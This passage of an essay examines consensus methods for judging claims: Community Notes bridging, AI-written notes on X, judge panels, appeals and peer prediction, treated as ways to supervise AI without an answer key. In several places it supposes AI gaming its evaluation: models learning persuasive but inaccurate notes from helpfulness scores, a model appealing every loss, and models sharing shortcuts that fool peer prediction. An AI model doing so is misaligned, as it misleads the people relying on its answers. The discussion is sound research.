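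Twitter tested the method by showing people misleading posts with or without notes. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the previous rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, reduced agreement by 22%. But Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. When they tested that algorithm in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, though this test also included notes with lower scores.

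*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports a less conclusive outside comparison, in which ten evaluators judged 80 notes from before the switch to bridging and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.155). Fewer notes also received a decision under bridging than under the old rule.

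*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did not win more support across opposing groups in four datasets from Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions. This is evidence against the concern that bridging favours vague statements that each side can interpret as it likes. The statements were about what people should do, so the result may not hold for factual notes.

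### AI-written notes on X

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, also tested AI-written corrections on Community Notes. They built an AI system that researched posts, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note and, if so, submitted one to X. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. A total of 42,521 contributors gave 108,169 ratings to these notes and to 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. X labeled the AI's notes as AI-written.

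Politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on the scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker's report that AI notes did better across the political spectrum is true of the simple averages, but most of the advantage came from the left and the centre.

X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. Timing probably explains part of this. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with 22 ratings keeps 71% of its unpenalized score, and a note with 51 keeps 85%.

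For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. The shares that would have qualified for display (2.4% and 1.9%) were too close to distinguish.

In this trial, tens of thousands of people supervised an AI system's work without an answer key. But they judged whether notes were helpful, and a note can seem helpful and still be wrong. Raters tended to say that the AI notes had neutral language and good sources, qualities a model could learn to imitate without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues warn that training on helpfulness scores could produce persuasive but inaccurate notes, or a bland style that offends nobody.

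### What bridging costs

Bridging leaves most posts without a correction. Laprevotte reports that X displays 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appears, and that Meta's version publishes 6%. *Fact-check?* found that only 3.3% of the posts users asked Grok about displayed a note. Grok answers much sooner, but its replies have not passed any test of human consensus, as Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) point out in *Asking Grok*.

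Many undisplayed notes on X have not divided people. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 undisplayed notes that met all the main conditions except the score of 0.40. About a third had good enough ratings but too few ratings. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger than those behind several notes that X has already displayed. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes.

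The method also takes a great deal of volunteer labor. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, or about 91 per note. If X displayed about 11% of those notes, there were more than 800 ratings for each note displayed. A developer who had to pay raters could use far fewer per answer, but would then have less evidence that the camps agreed.

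Someone also has to decide which divisions a note must bridge. X's algorithm places people on a single axis, which roughly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. They looked at notes that had many ratings and barely divided people politically. X had displayed 71.5% of those near the middle of the second axis, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle.

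Some of the undisplayed notes may have been less helpful, as Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge. But the second axis is especially relevant to fact-checking, because many checks rely on official statistics or public health agencies. Requiring agreement between people who trust these sources and people who don't would probably keep many of those checks from appearing.

### Panels and appeals

A panel of judges is a simpler way to avoid depending on one person. It reduces the effect of any one judge's carelessness or unusual standards, but not of errors the judges share. It also gives the developer a vote count instead of only a verdict.

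AI models can also form a panel. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) trained a model on its own solutions, keeping only those whose answers matched the consensus of other models. The model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 8.5 points, about 81% of the gain from training with the correct answers. A smaller model gained 4.5 points in mathematics, but its scores on two other tests fell slightly.

Mathematics suits this method because problems usually have one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that make independent errors rarely agree on a wrong answer. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer, and several models may have learned it from the same news coverage.

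Appeals can save labor by reserving large panels for difficult cases. Suppose three people judge each item, and nine more judge it if the first three disagree. At the rates Allen and colleagues found, 50.7% of items would go to the second panel. Each item would then need an average of 3 + 0.507 × 9 ≈ 7.6 judgments, compared with 12 if all twelve people judged every item.

An appeal is more useful if it has to include a reason, such as new evidence or another reading of the claim. Developers should also allow appeals against unanimous verdicts, since even a confident verdict may not last. PolitiFact, for example, withdrew its rating on the laboratory origin of COVID-19.

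There is still little direct evidence that appeals work as a way to supervise AI. One likely problem is that a model trained to win would appeal every loss unless it were penalized for failed appeals.

### Rewarding honest reports without an answer key

Panels work better when their members report what they really think. Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that reward raters by comparing their reports with other raters', so nobody needs to know the correct answer. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws the common lesson from this research that a system should not score people against a target they help to determine.

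Rewarding checkers only for agreement would backfire. In the earlier kappa example, two checkers each judged 100 claims and called 90 of them false, and they agreed on 84. If checker A stopped reading the claims and always answered "false", A would agree with B on 90 and receive a larger reward.

One version of peer prediction corrects for this by subtracting how often one rater's answer on one claim matches the other rater's answer on a different claim, where any match is a coincidence.

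| How the raters behave | Matches on the same claim | Matches on different claims | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rate honestly | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| A always answers "false" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Both go by the speaker's party | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The score is the numerator of kappa, which is agreement minus chance agreement. Honest rating now scores higher than always answering "false". But in the last row, where half the claims come from each of two parties, both raters call every claim from one party true and every claim from the other false, and this scores 25 times as high as honest rating.

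Peer prediction therefore gives each rater a reason to be honest if the others are honest, but it can't rule out raters all using the same shortcut. AI models with similar training could do this without any intention to cheat. The method addresses careless or strategic reporting, but not ambiguous wording or missing evidence. It doesn't reduce coverage, though at least two people have to rate many of the same claims.

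### When the minority is right

Bridging, panels and peer prediction all rely on agreement, and people can agree on something false. These methods may also pressure a minority that is right. In September 2022, Community Notes began to restrict who could write notes based on how often their ratings matched the final outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the middle. Controversial subjects also received relatively fewer notes. The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity, with contributors rating notes the way they expected the majority to.

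Bertani and colleagues also found that contributors became less polarized after the switch to bridging earlier that year, which they consider a good sign. The ratings alone can't show whether contributors are judging notes more fairly or hiding their views, because both would produce much the same pattern. X could find out by sometimes asking contributors for a second, private rating that doesn't affect their standing.

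X pressures contributors to conform by rewarding them for matching the outcome, but it could drop that reward and keep the bridging formula. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority. Their method predicted new ratings better than X's did, but that doesn't show that it selects more accurate notes.

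Even without pressure to conform, bridging can keep a correct group's view from being shown. If one camp has the facts right and the other rejects them, X displays no note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) notes that some researchers think bridging cannot moderate the most polarized content, perhaps by design. Bridging also blocks false notes that appeal to only one camp.

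An advantage of bridging is that the result doesn't depend on which judge a developer draws. If qualified judges split 55 to 45 along a familiar division, a bridging rule would usually withhold a verdict, which is safer than publishing the verdict of a randomly chosen judge.

Even with this defence, the outcome depends on who turns up to rate, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Withholding a verdict also has a different effect in training than on a social network, because a developer who trains only on answers that both camps accept gives the model no guidance on the claims that divide them. The model will probably keep answering those questions as it did before.
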